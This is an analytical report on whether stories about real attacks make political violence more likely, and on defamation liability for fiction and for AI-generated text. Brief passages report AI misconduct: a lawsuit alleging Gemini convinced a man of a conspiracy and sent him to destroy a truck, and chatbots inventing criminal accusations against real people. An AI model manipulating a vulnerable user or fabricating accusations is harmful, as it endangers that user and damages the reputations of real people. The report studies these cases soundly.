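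## Whether stories about real attacks make violence more likely

Stories can make readers slightly more willing to say that political violence is justified. There is much less evidence that they lead anyone to commit it. Attacks are so rare that even a large experiment would probably include no future attackers. Researchers therefore measure attitudes instead, or look for patterns in the dates of past attacks.

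A story might contribute to violence by persuading readers that it is justified, by giving an attacker fame that others want, or by making threats against a particular person seem normal. These possibilities call for different rules. Changing the gunman's name in a monologue would deny him fame but leave his argument intact. One satirical poem about a minister's death may have no effect, but ten thousand might change what people think is acceptable to say about her.

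### Persuading readers that violence is justified

Stories have a small persuasive effect. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that agreed with it, based on 7,132 people. Exposure therefore accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies with 978 people. Results were mixed on whether it matters that a story is fictional.

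*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger analysis, found effects in the same direction. It combined 77 experiments involving 24,380 people in 12 countries. Stories shifted attitudes by 0.276 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.21. The shift in attitudes is enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The effects were about as large after a delay as immediately after the story, but smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories or online.

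Most of those experiments tested stories meant to improve health or reduce prejudice, and all of them used film, television or audio. Written stories may be less persuasive. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, reports a significant effect for audio and video but not for print. Rahmani and colleagues also found no significant difference between stories and factual messages with the same content, although only 14 comparisons tested this. A gunman's monologue may therefore persuade readers about as well as an essay making the same argument.

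The experiments closest to political violence used *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a government that makes children fight to the death on television. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, had people read a passage from the novel and watch scenes from the film, then rate how justified various actions are against a government perceived as unjust, from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable). Across three experiments with 550 people in this comparison, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 among those who had seen the story and 20 among those who had seen nothing. For violent protest, the averages were 27 and 21. Support for civil disobedience didn't change.

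Violent images alone don't seem to explain this. In a summary for the political science website Good Authority, Jones and Paris report that violent clips from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, and that news reports and footage of real, bloody protests in Thailand had little effect. The effect appears to come from the plot of *The Hunger Games*, in which ordinary people suffer under a cruel elite and fight back. This weakens the case for a rule about names, because the story contains no real politicians.

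The experiments don't isolate the effect of the text, because everyone in the story group both read and watched. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result to count as significant. In the third experiment, the differences from the group that saw nothing were not significant for either violent protest or armed rebellion. Agreeing that people may rebel against a tyranny, as the American Declaration of Independence argues, is also very different from wanting to shoot a minister.

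Some readers may react more strongly than the average suggests. Before the 2010 midterm elections, Kalmoe ran three experiments, two of them nationally representative, in which people saw one of two versions of the same political advertisements. He explains in Good Authority that a politician promised to "work hard" on the economy in the mild version and used a violent metaphor, such as fighting for it, in the other. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, the metaphors had no apparent effect on the population as a whole but increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. An AI assistant can't normally tell whether a user has an aggressive personality, or who else will read the story.

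### What surveys of support for violence measure

All of these experiments rely on surveys, and surveys about political violence have a serious measurement problem. In earlier surveys, between 8 and 40 percent of Americans appeared to support political violence. But some respondents click through surveys without reading them, and many questions are so vague that a "yes" could refer to almost anything. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues corrected for both problems in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) and arrived at a median of 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in the earlier research.

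A later study, *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (Ohio State's IDEA, 2025), describes a survey in which an AI interviewer asked people what they meant by their answers. Most of those who had seemed to support political violence had misunderstood the question, for example by taking "force" to mean legal pressure. The study also cites others in which only about 3 percent of people expressed support when asked directly about current violence in the United States.

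This criticism weakens the *Hunger Games* result but doesn't refute it. Careless respondents should be equally common in both groups, so they would obscure a difference, not create one. When Jones and Paris kept only the people who answered all three quiz questions correctly, the effect on support for violent action was still about 6 points. Vague wording is a bigger concern. After an hour or less with *The Hunger Games*, "an unjust government" may bring to mind a worse government than it did before, without any change in people's principles.

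Far more people also approve of violence than commit it. Three percent of American adults is about eight million people, and almost none of them will attack anyone. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, a national survey report, notes that attitudes and behaviour are related but that there are many reasons why support for violence may not lead to it. So there is fairly good evidence that stories shift stated attitudes, but only weak evidence that this shift produces attacks.

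### Fame and imitation

Research on imitation mostly concerns news, not fiction. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, studied 232 American mass killings between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four victims. Their model treats the number of killings expected on a given day as a sum:

*expected killings = background rate + N × the fading influence of earlier killings*

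The best estimate was that each killing with guns set off an average of 0.30 new killings, with a plausible range from 0.12 to 0.56, and that this influence lasted an average of 13 days. On these figures, a killing raises the chance of another the next day by about two percentage points. The estimate for school shootings was 0.22.

Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion in shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these are less sensational. This does little to support the idea that fame matters, because the estimate for the smaller shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for the larger ones but much less precise. The researchers also didn't measure news coverage.

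Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek analysed the same killings in 2017 and found no contagion. They tested whether more killings than expected fell within 14 days of the previous one. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test could hardly have detected contagion. Under their contagion model, 71 percent of killings should fall within 14 days, compared with 69 percent if the dates are random. The model predicts more killings than chance would in the first few days and fewer after about a week, and by day 14 the two differences nearly cancel out. Their arithmetic is convincing, although they were defending their own work.

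However, it shows only that the killings cluster. In The Trace (2023), the criminologist James Alan Fox argues that events can cluster because of outside forces such as economic conditions, and points out that school shootings happen only when schools are open. In 2021, he and four co-authors included the amount of news coverage in their analysis and found no sign that it caused further shootings. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* did find a link between online coverage and later shootings, but it considered only coverage of the most recent incident.

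Both sides could be partly right. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on media and violence, points out that studies of overall rates can't show whether a particular killer imitated another. A few attackers may copy famous predecessors without changing the total much, especially if they would have attacked anyway. The paper also cites the criminologist Ray Surette, who concluded that copycat crime is more common when media supply a technique that criminals can use, and rarer in expressive violence. The criminals who borrowed the passport trick from *The Day of the Jackal* fit that pattern.

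It is therefore plausible but disputed that news coverage of attacks leads to more attacks, and the evidence has little direct bearing on fiction. By the time someone asks an assistant to write a gunman's monologue, the news has usually made him famous. A widely read story could still keep his name in circulation, which is a reason to change it. A rule about public figures may have the opposite effect, because it protects the politician who was shot but may not cover the attacker.

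### Making threats seem normal

People judge what is acceptable partly by what they think others accept, and they often misjudge what others accept. According to More in Common's *From Our Archives*, Americans tend to overestimate how much their political opponents support violence. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found that a short factual correction of this mistake reduced people's own support for violence by about a third, in studies with 4,741 people in total.

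If correcting an exaggerated belief reduces support for violence, strengthening the belief might increase it. A voter who sees hundreds of poems about the death of her party's leader might conclude that the other side wants him dead, and become more willing to excuse violence in return. But this is an inference from an experiment that corrected the belief and didn't use fiction. Rahmani and colleagues found that stories had a positive effect on people's sense of what others approve of, but it was not statistically significant because few studies had measured it.

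This possibility has the weakest evidence of all. It also matters little for any single poem, because readers can infer almost nothing about what millions of other people think from one joke about a falling statue. The number of poems and how they circulate would matter more, but an assistant can't determine either by judging each request separately.

### *The Turner Diaries* and the Oklahoma City bombing

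The best-known case of a novel linked to an attack is *The Turner Diaries* (1978), by the American neo-Nazi leader William Luther Pierce. It is written as the diary of Earl Turner, a member of a white supremacist underground that blows up the FBI's headquarters with a truck bomb and goes on to commit genocide. On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb of similar size and design, killing 168 people.

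The evidence that *The Turner Diaries* influenced Timothy McVeigh is unusually strong. *The Turner Legacy* (Berger, 2016) describes how McVeigh sold the novel at gun shows, pressed it on fellow soldiers and sent his sister a copy with passages highlighted. When police arrested him, they found photocopied pages from it in his car. He and his accomplice built the bomb in the same steps as the novel's protagonist, Earl Turner. Prosecutors called the novel a blueprint for the bombing, according to Bruce Hoffman and Jacob Ware in extracts from their own book published by the think tank ICCT.

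This shows that McVeigh took ideas and probably a method from the book, but not that the bombing wouldn't have happened without it. The envelope in his car also held news clippings about the siege at Waco, Texas, where 76 members of a religious sect had died exactly two years before the bombing. McVeigh was furious with the government about Waco, and Pierce said that it inspired the bombing. Pierce had an interest in saying so, but the claim was not unreasonable. McVeigh also used other sources to build the bomb. He first sent for the novel because he was already worried about gun control, so he may have been heading toward violence anyway.

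Counts of deaths linked to *The Turner Diaries* also need care. Berger links the novel to at least 200 murders in at least 40 attacks and hate crimes, with most of the deaths in the Oklahoma City bombing. He warns that reporters were more likely to mention the book once it was notorious, and in some of his cases the evidence is little more than that the killer had a copy. The Counter Extremism Project's *The Turner Diaries' Ties to Extremists* attributes 248 deaths to just three attacks, including one in Norway. The Norwegian attack must be Anders Breivik's massacre of 77 people in 2011. Berger calls its connection to the novel speculative because Breivik's manifesto never mentions the book.

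Most of the book's readers did not commit attacks. According to Hoffman and Ware, it has sold between 200,000 and 500,000 copies. Even if a hundred of its readers became attackers, which is more than Berger lists, that would be at most one attacker for every 2,000 copies sold. In a later essay, Berger observes that the dystopian genre is enormous and that only a handful of its books have influenced political events at all.

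He attributes the novel's unusual effect partly to its repeated calls to action and to an ideology so simple that racists of many kinds could adopt it. The novel is also close to a terrorism manual. A rule based on how a story treats violence would exclude the calls to action, and a ban on instructions would exclude the manual-like material. A rule about living public figures would let an assistant write nearly all of the novel, because Turner and his comrades are invented.

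### What generated text adds

An assistant can write more stories than any author, fit them to one reader and keep talking to that reader afterwards.

Volume probably matters least for persuasion, because readers have limited time and violent fiction was plentiful before chatbots. Tailoring may also matter less than people fear, since experiments have often found that personalised political messages are little more persuasive than one good general message. Conversation is more worrying, and researchers have studied it closely over the past two years.

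*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale, the models shifted opinions about British policies by 8.2 points more than members of the public did and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The models were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

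The AI's advantage came from writing a lot, quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. That suggests the models win by supplying a lot of information, which a fictional gunman's monologue doesn't usually do.

Commercial models are also more persuasive than ordinary political advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the strictest published rule on fiction about politicians, and xAI, which makes Grok, has the loosest.

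People may also resist a chatbot's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters such as the best time of day to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Psychologists have long suspected that absorbing stories also weaken counter-argument, so a long roleplay with a chatbot might weaken it in both ways.

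Hidden persuasion works much less well than open persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single openly persuasive conversation. A political slant hidden in an assistant's everyday answers therefore seems less of a concern than a conversation in which it openly argues for a position.

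None of this is evidence about persuading people to commit violence. Killing someone means risking prison or death and overcoming a strong inhibition that most people have, whereas changing one's mind about a tax carries no such risk and a donation costs a few pounds. The closest experiments concern conspiracy theories, which sometimes feature in attackers' motives. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with 3,996 Americans, that models could raise belief in a conspiracy about as well as they could lower it. But the conversations that promoted a conspiracy had little effect on the social media posts participants then drafted, and later corrections reversed the change in belief.

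The people of most concern already sympathise with the gunman, and experiments that try to change minds are weak evidence about them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their views on subjects such as housing and immigration, but that attempts to make them more confident failed. If this also holds for extreme views, a chatbot that agrees with an angry man may not make him angrier. The finding might not hold for someone who is isolated or delusional and talks to the chatbot for weeks.

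The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit against Google by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. The family alleges that Gemini convinced him he was at the centre of a conspiracy and sent him to Miami airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck. No truck appeared, and he later killed himself. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy roleplay. The allegations don't establish the cause, but they describe a relationship that lasted weeks, which is quite different from a request for a chapter of fiction.

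So far there is little sign that AI persuasion has large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as in studies, its influence should be visible by now, and it isn't. This is somewhat reassuring about elections but less so about violence, because an effect on one user in a million would be too small for any poll to detect and could still produce a serious number of attacks.

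### Studies that could settle more

A good test of persuasion would use written stories about a real, recent attack. Researchers could randomly assign readers to a gunman's persuasive monologue, the same monologue with invented names, a confused and self-pitying version, an essay with the same arguments, or a story on another subject. They would ask readers about their support for specific crimes, as Westwood and colleagues recommend, and ask again a month later. They would need about 4,300 readers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 2.9 to 4 percent. That is roughly eight times the total number of people in the *Hunger Games* comparison.

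The most useful evidence on whether the prospect of fame encourages attacks would come from attacks that received unusually little coverage by chance, for example because an earthquake happened the same day. If fewer attacks followed them than followed similar attacks on quiet news days, economic conditions or the school calendar would not easily explain the difference. To test whether violent jokes make threats seem normal, researchers could vary how many such jokes people see about one politician, then measure what those people think others accept and whether they would report a real threat.

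None of these studies would observe an attack. The companies that make assistants could get closer by checking how many users later arrested for political violence had asked for fiction about attacks, and comparing them with similar users who were never arrested. If both groups asked equally often, it would be hard to argue that the requests are a useful warning sign. A difference would be harder to interpret, since people planning violence may seek out violent stories, as McVeigh did. Outside researchers can't make the comparison without the companies' records.

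## When fiction defames a real person, and who answers for generated text

A minister who appears in a thriller as the secret organiser of a bombing can sue the author for defamation, even if the book is labelled a novel. But some of what she must prove is much harder to establish against a novelist than against a newspaper.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) sets out the elements of defamation in Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach someone else who would understand it as defamatory, and cause injury. American law also generally requires a false statement of fact and some degree of fault.

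The invented plot easily meets several of these requirements. Accusing someone of ordering a bombing is plainly defamatory, the author uses the minister's real name, and one reader is enough for publication. The accusation is also false, because the author made it up. In England, the author would have to prove that it was true.

The minister will find it harder to show that readers would take the accusation as fact, since people who buy thrillers expect conspiracies. Her chances improve if the bombing really happened, nobody has been convicted, and the author gets the dates, the street and her travel schedule right. Readers might then take the one invented part for an open secret. She also has to show harm, which in England means serious harm to her reputation. That is more likely with a bestseller than with a story forty people read online.

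The last element is fault. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a $500,000 award to an Alabama official over errors in a civil rights advertisement. It held that a public official must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term has little to do with spite. Later cases extended the rule to public figures generally, while private people usually have to prove only carelessness.

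This test protects reporters who make honest mistakes, but it fits fiction badly. A novelist always knows that her plot is false.

### A therapist and his fictional double

Paul Bindrim, a California psychologist, ran group therapy sessions in the nude. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended one after agreeing in writing not to disclose what happened there. Her novel *Touching* then portrayed Dr. Simon Herford, a fat psychiatrist with long white hair who runs similar sessions and shouts obscenities at his patients. Bindrim was clean-shaven and had short hair.

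In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (Kingsley, 1979), the court upheld the jury's verdict for Bindrim. The test was whether a reasonable reader would understand the character, Herford, to be Bindrim, acting as the book described. Three witnesses had recognised Bindrim, and his own tapes showed how closely the novel followed a real session. The court also found actual malice, because Mitchell had attended the session and knew that Bindrim had not behaved like Herford.

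The dissenting judge thought it absurd to infer malice from the fact that fiction is false. He also noticed that Bindrim's lawyers treated every similarity between the character and their client as proof of identification, and every difference as a libel. On that reasoning, an author who changes a real person's behaviour to disguise him strengthens the case against herself.

Mitchell's publisher, Doubleday, was not held liable for the hardback because she had assured it that the characters were invented. But the court held it liable for the paperback, which it permitted after Bindrim's lawyer had complained. Mitchell and Doubleday together owed $50,000, and Doubleday owed another $25,000 in punitive damages. Goodale (1980) reports in *Stranger Than Fiction* that Doubleday then sued Mitchell for delivering a libellous book, and that some publishing lawyers thought the ruling had jeopardised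 much of America's future fiction.

Those fears were exaggerated, since successful libel suits over American novels have remained rare. An earlier case that Kingsley discusses shows why. The widow of a real murder victim sued over *Anatomy of a Murder*, a novel based on the trial, and lost because the fictional widow was so unlike her that nobody who knew her could reasonably have confused the two.

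### Satire that nobody should believe

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell describes losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take this as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award. A public figure can't avoid the rule in *Sullivan* by suing for distress instead, however outrageous the satire is. The poem about the leader and the falling statue is therefore safe in the United States, even if it deeply hurts him.

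*New Times v. Isaacks* (2004) arose from a real case about violent fiction. A Texas judge had sent a 13-year-old to juvenile detention over a Halloween story that described shooting a teacher and classmates. The *Dallas Observer* responded with a deadpan fake news report in which the same judge jails a six-year-old for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Some readers believed it, and the judge and the district attorney sued.

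The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper. It judged the article by how a reasonable reader would understand the whole piece, not by whether some people had been fooled. It also adapted the actual malice test to satire, requiring the plaintiffs to show that the publisher knew reasonable readers could take the article as fact, or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

That answers the objection in the *Bindrim* dissent, although courts outside Texas don't have to follow it. If it applied to the invented plot, the minister would need evidence of what the author expected readers to believe, such as an interview in which the author said the book is "what really happened."

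### Disclaimers and changed names

The notice that any resemblance to real people is coincidental became common largely because of a film about a political assassination. MGM's *Rasputin and the Empress* (1932) dramatised the killing of Rasputin by Prince Felix Yusupov and others. The studio changed the names of the prince and his wife, Irina, and had Rasputin seduce or rape the character based on her. She said she had never met Rasputin. An English jury awarded her £25,000 for defamation, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1934.

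A notice can help show how a reasonable reader would understand a book, but it won't help much if the rest of the book contradicts it. Suppose the thriller's author renames the minister but keeps her job, her husband's illness and her best-known speech. Anyone who follows politics will recognise her, and the notice will look like a formality.

An invented name can also lead to a libel claim in England. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper had published a comic sketch in which a churchwarden called Artemus Jones misbehaves in France. A real barrister of that name sued and won £1,750, although the writer said he had never heard of him. Modern English law allows a publisher to offer a correction and compensation for an accidental libel. But an assistant that makes up thousands of names will occasionally choose one that belongs to a real councillor, so an author should search for the name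 before publishing.

### A French novel about real racist killings

In 1995 skinheads at a march by the far-right Front National threw a young Moroccan, Brahim Bouaram, into the Seine, and party militants killed Ibrahim Ali in Marseille. Mathieu Lindon drew on both killings for his 1998 novel *Le Procès de Jean-Marie Le Pen* ("Jean-Marie Le Pen on Trial"). In the novel, a party member murders a young man of North African descent, and other characters argue about whether Le Pen, the party's real-life leader, shares the blame.

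Le Pen and his party brought criminal defamation proceedings over Lindon's novel. The European Court of Human Rights judgment *Lindon, Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v. France* (2007) describes how the Paris Court of Appeal examined each disputed passage and asked whether the author had distanced himself from it. In one passage, the hero's boyfriend warns that the party beats up people who leave it. The Court of Appeal found that this was not defamatory because nothing showed that Lindon shared the character's opinion.

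Three other passages were defamatory. In one, demonstrators call Le Pen "the chief of a gang of killers", and the narrator doesn't contradict them. In another, the hero, a lawyer, tells the court that the murder was exactly what Le Pen advocates. In the third, he calls Le Pen a vampire who sometimes feeds on his voters' blood. The judges thought the lawyer was speaking for Lindon. They fined Lindon and his publisher 15,000 francs each (about €2,290) and ordered them to pay damages.

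The Strasbourg court found no violation of their freedom of expression. It accepted that courts don't usually need to separate facts from opinions in a novel. But when a novel includes real people, a court may ask whether the novel's accusations have some factual basis. The Strasbourg court also thought the passages were liable to stir up violence and hatred.

Four of the seventeen judges dissented, calling the test of the author's distance "a very fragile foundation" for a conviction. They also argued that Le Pen's own convictions, which included inciting racial hatred and physical violence, provided a sufficient factual basis. The dissent is more persuasive on the vampire comparison, which nobody takes literally, than on the claim that Le Pen advocated a murder.

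The Paris court's method closely resembles the view that an assistant should judge how a story treats violence, and with either, it is hard to tell a character's opinions from the author's. The court's method would also count against the author of the invented plot, because the narrator simply reports that the minister ordered the bombing, which leaves the author no distance from the accusation.

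The newspaper *Libération* printed a petition in which 97 writers defended the novel, repeated the disputed passages and offered to put them in novels of their own. The courts fined the newspaper's publication director the same amount as Lindon, partly because the passages were more damaging outside the novel.

### Who can sue after an attack

Under English and American law, the dead cannot be defamed, so an assassinated politician's family usually cannot sue over a novel. Clint Eastwood's film *Richard Jewell* (2019), about a security guard whom the FBI and the press wrongly suspected of bombing the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, shows how harsh this rule can be. It depicts a real reporter, Kathy Scruggs, offering an FBI agent sex for information. Her old newspaper said this was false and demanded a disclaimer, but Scruggs had died in 2001 and nobody could sue on her behalf.

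Some countries give the dead more protection. In France, heirs can sue an author who attacked a dead relative in order to damage the heirs' own honour. German courts banned Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* because its ambitious actor resembled Gustaf Gründgens, who had already died. The Federal Constitutional Court left the ban in place in 1971 after its judges split evenly.

Living people pose a greater legal risk for the gunman's monologue, and the politician may not be the most likely to sue. Suppose the gunman says that his mother beat him and that a hotel receptionist gave him the victim's room number. If both claims are false, both women could have a case. Neither is a public figure, so in most American states carelessness about the truth would be enough to establish fault. Changing the receptionist's name won't help much if only one receptionist was on duty that night.

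A suspect who hasn't been tried can also sue. A fictional monologue in which he explains why he fired attributes to him a confession he never made, and he may turn out to be the wrong man. After a conviction he has little reputation left to protect, but the author could still defame him by adding a crime he didn't commit.

In the United Kingdom, publishing the monologue before the trial could also be contempt of court. Once the police have made an arrest or a court has issued a warrant, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids publications that create a substantial risk of serious prejudice to the case, whatever the author intended. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A widely shared monologue that uses the suspect's real name shortly before a jury trial is an obvious danger, though the same story in a small magazine a year earlier probably isn't. The Act protects good-faith discussion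 of public affairs if the risk to the trial is merely incidental, but a story narrated by the defendant is unlikely to qualify.

American courts have much less power than British courts to punish publishers for prejudicing a trial, and usually rely on careful jury selection instead. An assistant without access to recent news may have no information about an arrest, so it can't reliably warn a British author about contempt of court.

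### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The defamation suits against AI companies so far concern false answers to factual questions, not fiction. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT generated a false summary in which the suit accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

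In May 2025, a judge ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which Goldman (2025) describes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT's output had also included a warning that it could not open the link to the lawsuit.

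Second, Walters could not prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would make the company liable for every error, no matter how much care it took. Walters was also a public figure. An expert witness called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut that testimony. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

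Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much. If disclaimers were always enough to avoid liability, nobody could win such a suit. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that Walters would probably have failed in England too, because an accusation can hardly cause serious harm when its only reader doesn't believe it. But English courts haven't yet decided who, if anyone, is the publisher of a chatbot's answer. Tedone expects disclaimers to count for less as people trust AI more.

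### Robby Starbuck's suits

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in 2025 because its AI had generated the false claim that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement created no precedent, and the article noted that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by an AI chatbot.

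In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over 22 false statements, including invented rape accusations and an invented assault conviction. In July 2026 Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. She did not decide whether Google was liable, because at that stage she had to treat Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win.

The main difference from *Walters* is that Starbuck had complained first. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared. A company that knows about a falsehood and does nothing looks more reckless than one that has never heard of it. Adams left Google's disclaimers for later because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them.

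Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He cites output in which Google's AI "admitted" that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had built it to harm people like him. Adams let these claims stand for now. But a chatbot usually has no access to such information, and Starbuck's lawsuit is based on this one being unreliable.

Starbuck also says he fears an attack by someone who believes the accusations, particularly since the assassination of Charlie Kirk. Police have arrested a man for threatening to kill Starbuck. False stories about real people can therefore endanger them as well as create legal problems, and a thriller could also put a real minister in danger if it convinced an angry reader that the minister is a murderer.

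Private plaintiffs may find these suits easier to win. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert mentions that a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, had stalled over whether a state or federal court should hear it. The company won't have to prove actual malice if a court decides it isn't a public figure.

In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers that had appeared in its AI search summaries. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike ordinary search results. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers for themselves, and Google plans to appeal.

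### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If someone posts the thriller to a fiction forum, the minister generally can't sue the forum. But the protection covers only information that another person or company provides, and the law counts anyone who helps create it, even in part, as a provider.

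On that wording, Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company when its model makes up an accusation. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, giving AI-generated poetry as an example, and the two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have said they didn't intend it to cover generative AI. None of this is a binding ruling. Google did not use Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and the judgment in *Walters* didn't depend on it either.

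Section 230's protection is shrinking in related cases. In *Bouck*, a court let a lawsuit over online advertising proceed on the theory that a platform's AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. The ruling is preliminary and doesn't bind other courts (Katten, *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the law was valuable mainly because it ended bad cases before they became expensive.

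An AI company has a stronger argument against liability when a user requests defamatory fiction than when its assistant makes a factual error, because the user supplies the accusation. If a novelist pastes in a chapter that accuses a real minister and asks only for better punctuation, the novelist is solely responsible for the libel. The company's argument is weaker if the assistant invents a memo and a bank transfer that make the accusation more believable.

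### Who would answer for the invented plot

A company is very unlikely to be liable just for showing the thriller to the novelist who asked for it. Riehl wanted facts and got a falsehood, and the judge still thought that no reasonable person in his position would have believed it. The novelist has even less reason to believe the text, knowing that it was made up on request.

If the novelist publishes the book, the minister will probably sue her and her publisher. OpenAI argued in *Walters* that its terms describe ChatGPT's output as "draft language" and make users responsible for whatever they publish. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) reports that the company also called ChatGPT a "private drafting tool" and argued that an answer to one user isn't publication. In January 2024, the court refused to dismiss the case on those arguments. The arguments fit a novelist's draft better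 than a journalist's research, but the minister never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the terms alone can't stop her from suing the company.

To win against the company in the United States, she would have to prove that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice, but probably nobody at the company has read the thriller. A complaint could change that, as it did for Doubleday and may for Google. In 2025 Google withdrew its Gemma model from one of its developer tools after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had generated a false rape allegation against her. But telling the company that a story is false proves little when the user asked for fiction, because everyone involved already knows it is false. Under the Texas test, the minister would have to show that the company knew readers were likely to believe the story.

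Text that looks like fact is riskier. A thriller writer might ask for a fictional leaked memo or news report to use in a novel, and either could circulate separately from the book. That risk is the strongest reason for a rule like Anthropic's on invented quotes.

The assistant may also add a falsehood that the novelist didn't ask for. Suppose she wants realistic background on the minister, and the assistant invents an old bribery investigation, which she believes and includes. In the United States, she may not have acted with actual malice, because she thought it was true, and the company can point to its warnings, so the minister could have a damaged reputation and nobody to recover damages from. In England, the novelist could be liable even for an honest mistake, so she has more reason to check the background than the plot.

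## What publishers, broadcasters and platforms do with fiction about attacks

A large publisher will usually pay a lawyer to read a thriller about a real minister before it goes on sale. If the novelist posts the same story on a fan-fiction site, it appears almost immediately and nobody checks it first. Broadcasters, online retailers and social networks fall in between, and their rules on fiction about attacks depend a good deal on how much of it they see before the public does.

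### What a publisher's lawyer looks for

No regulator oversees novels in Britain or the United States, and book publishers there have no common code on stories about real violence. They rely on the *legal read*, in which a media lawyer marks passages in the manuscript that could lead to a claim for defamation or invasion of privacy or, in Britain, a prosecution for contempt of court. The author then has to say where each marked passage came from. Some have a good source, and the author can often fix the others by cutting a detail or changing a character's job.

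The trade site The Knowledge describes similar checks for factual drama on screen. It says producers should establish early which characters are still alive, whether the script will make defamatory claims or disclose private information, and where the story moves from fact to pure fiction. These checks would immediately flag the invented plot and would also flag the hotel receptionist in the gunman's monologue, whom a rule about public figures would not cover.

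Authors usually promise in their contracts that the book libels nobody, and agree to cover the publisher's losses if it does. Doubleday relied on such an agreement when it sued its own novelist over *Touching*. Grok's terms of service put a similar burden on users, who don't get a lawyer's advice in return.

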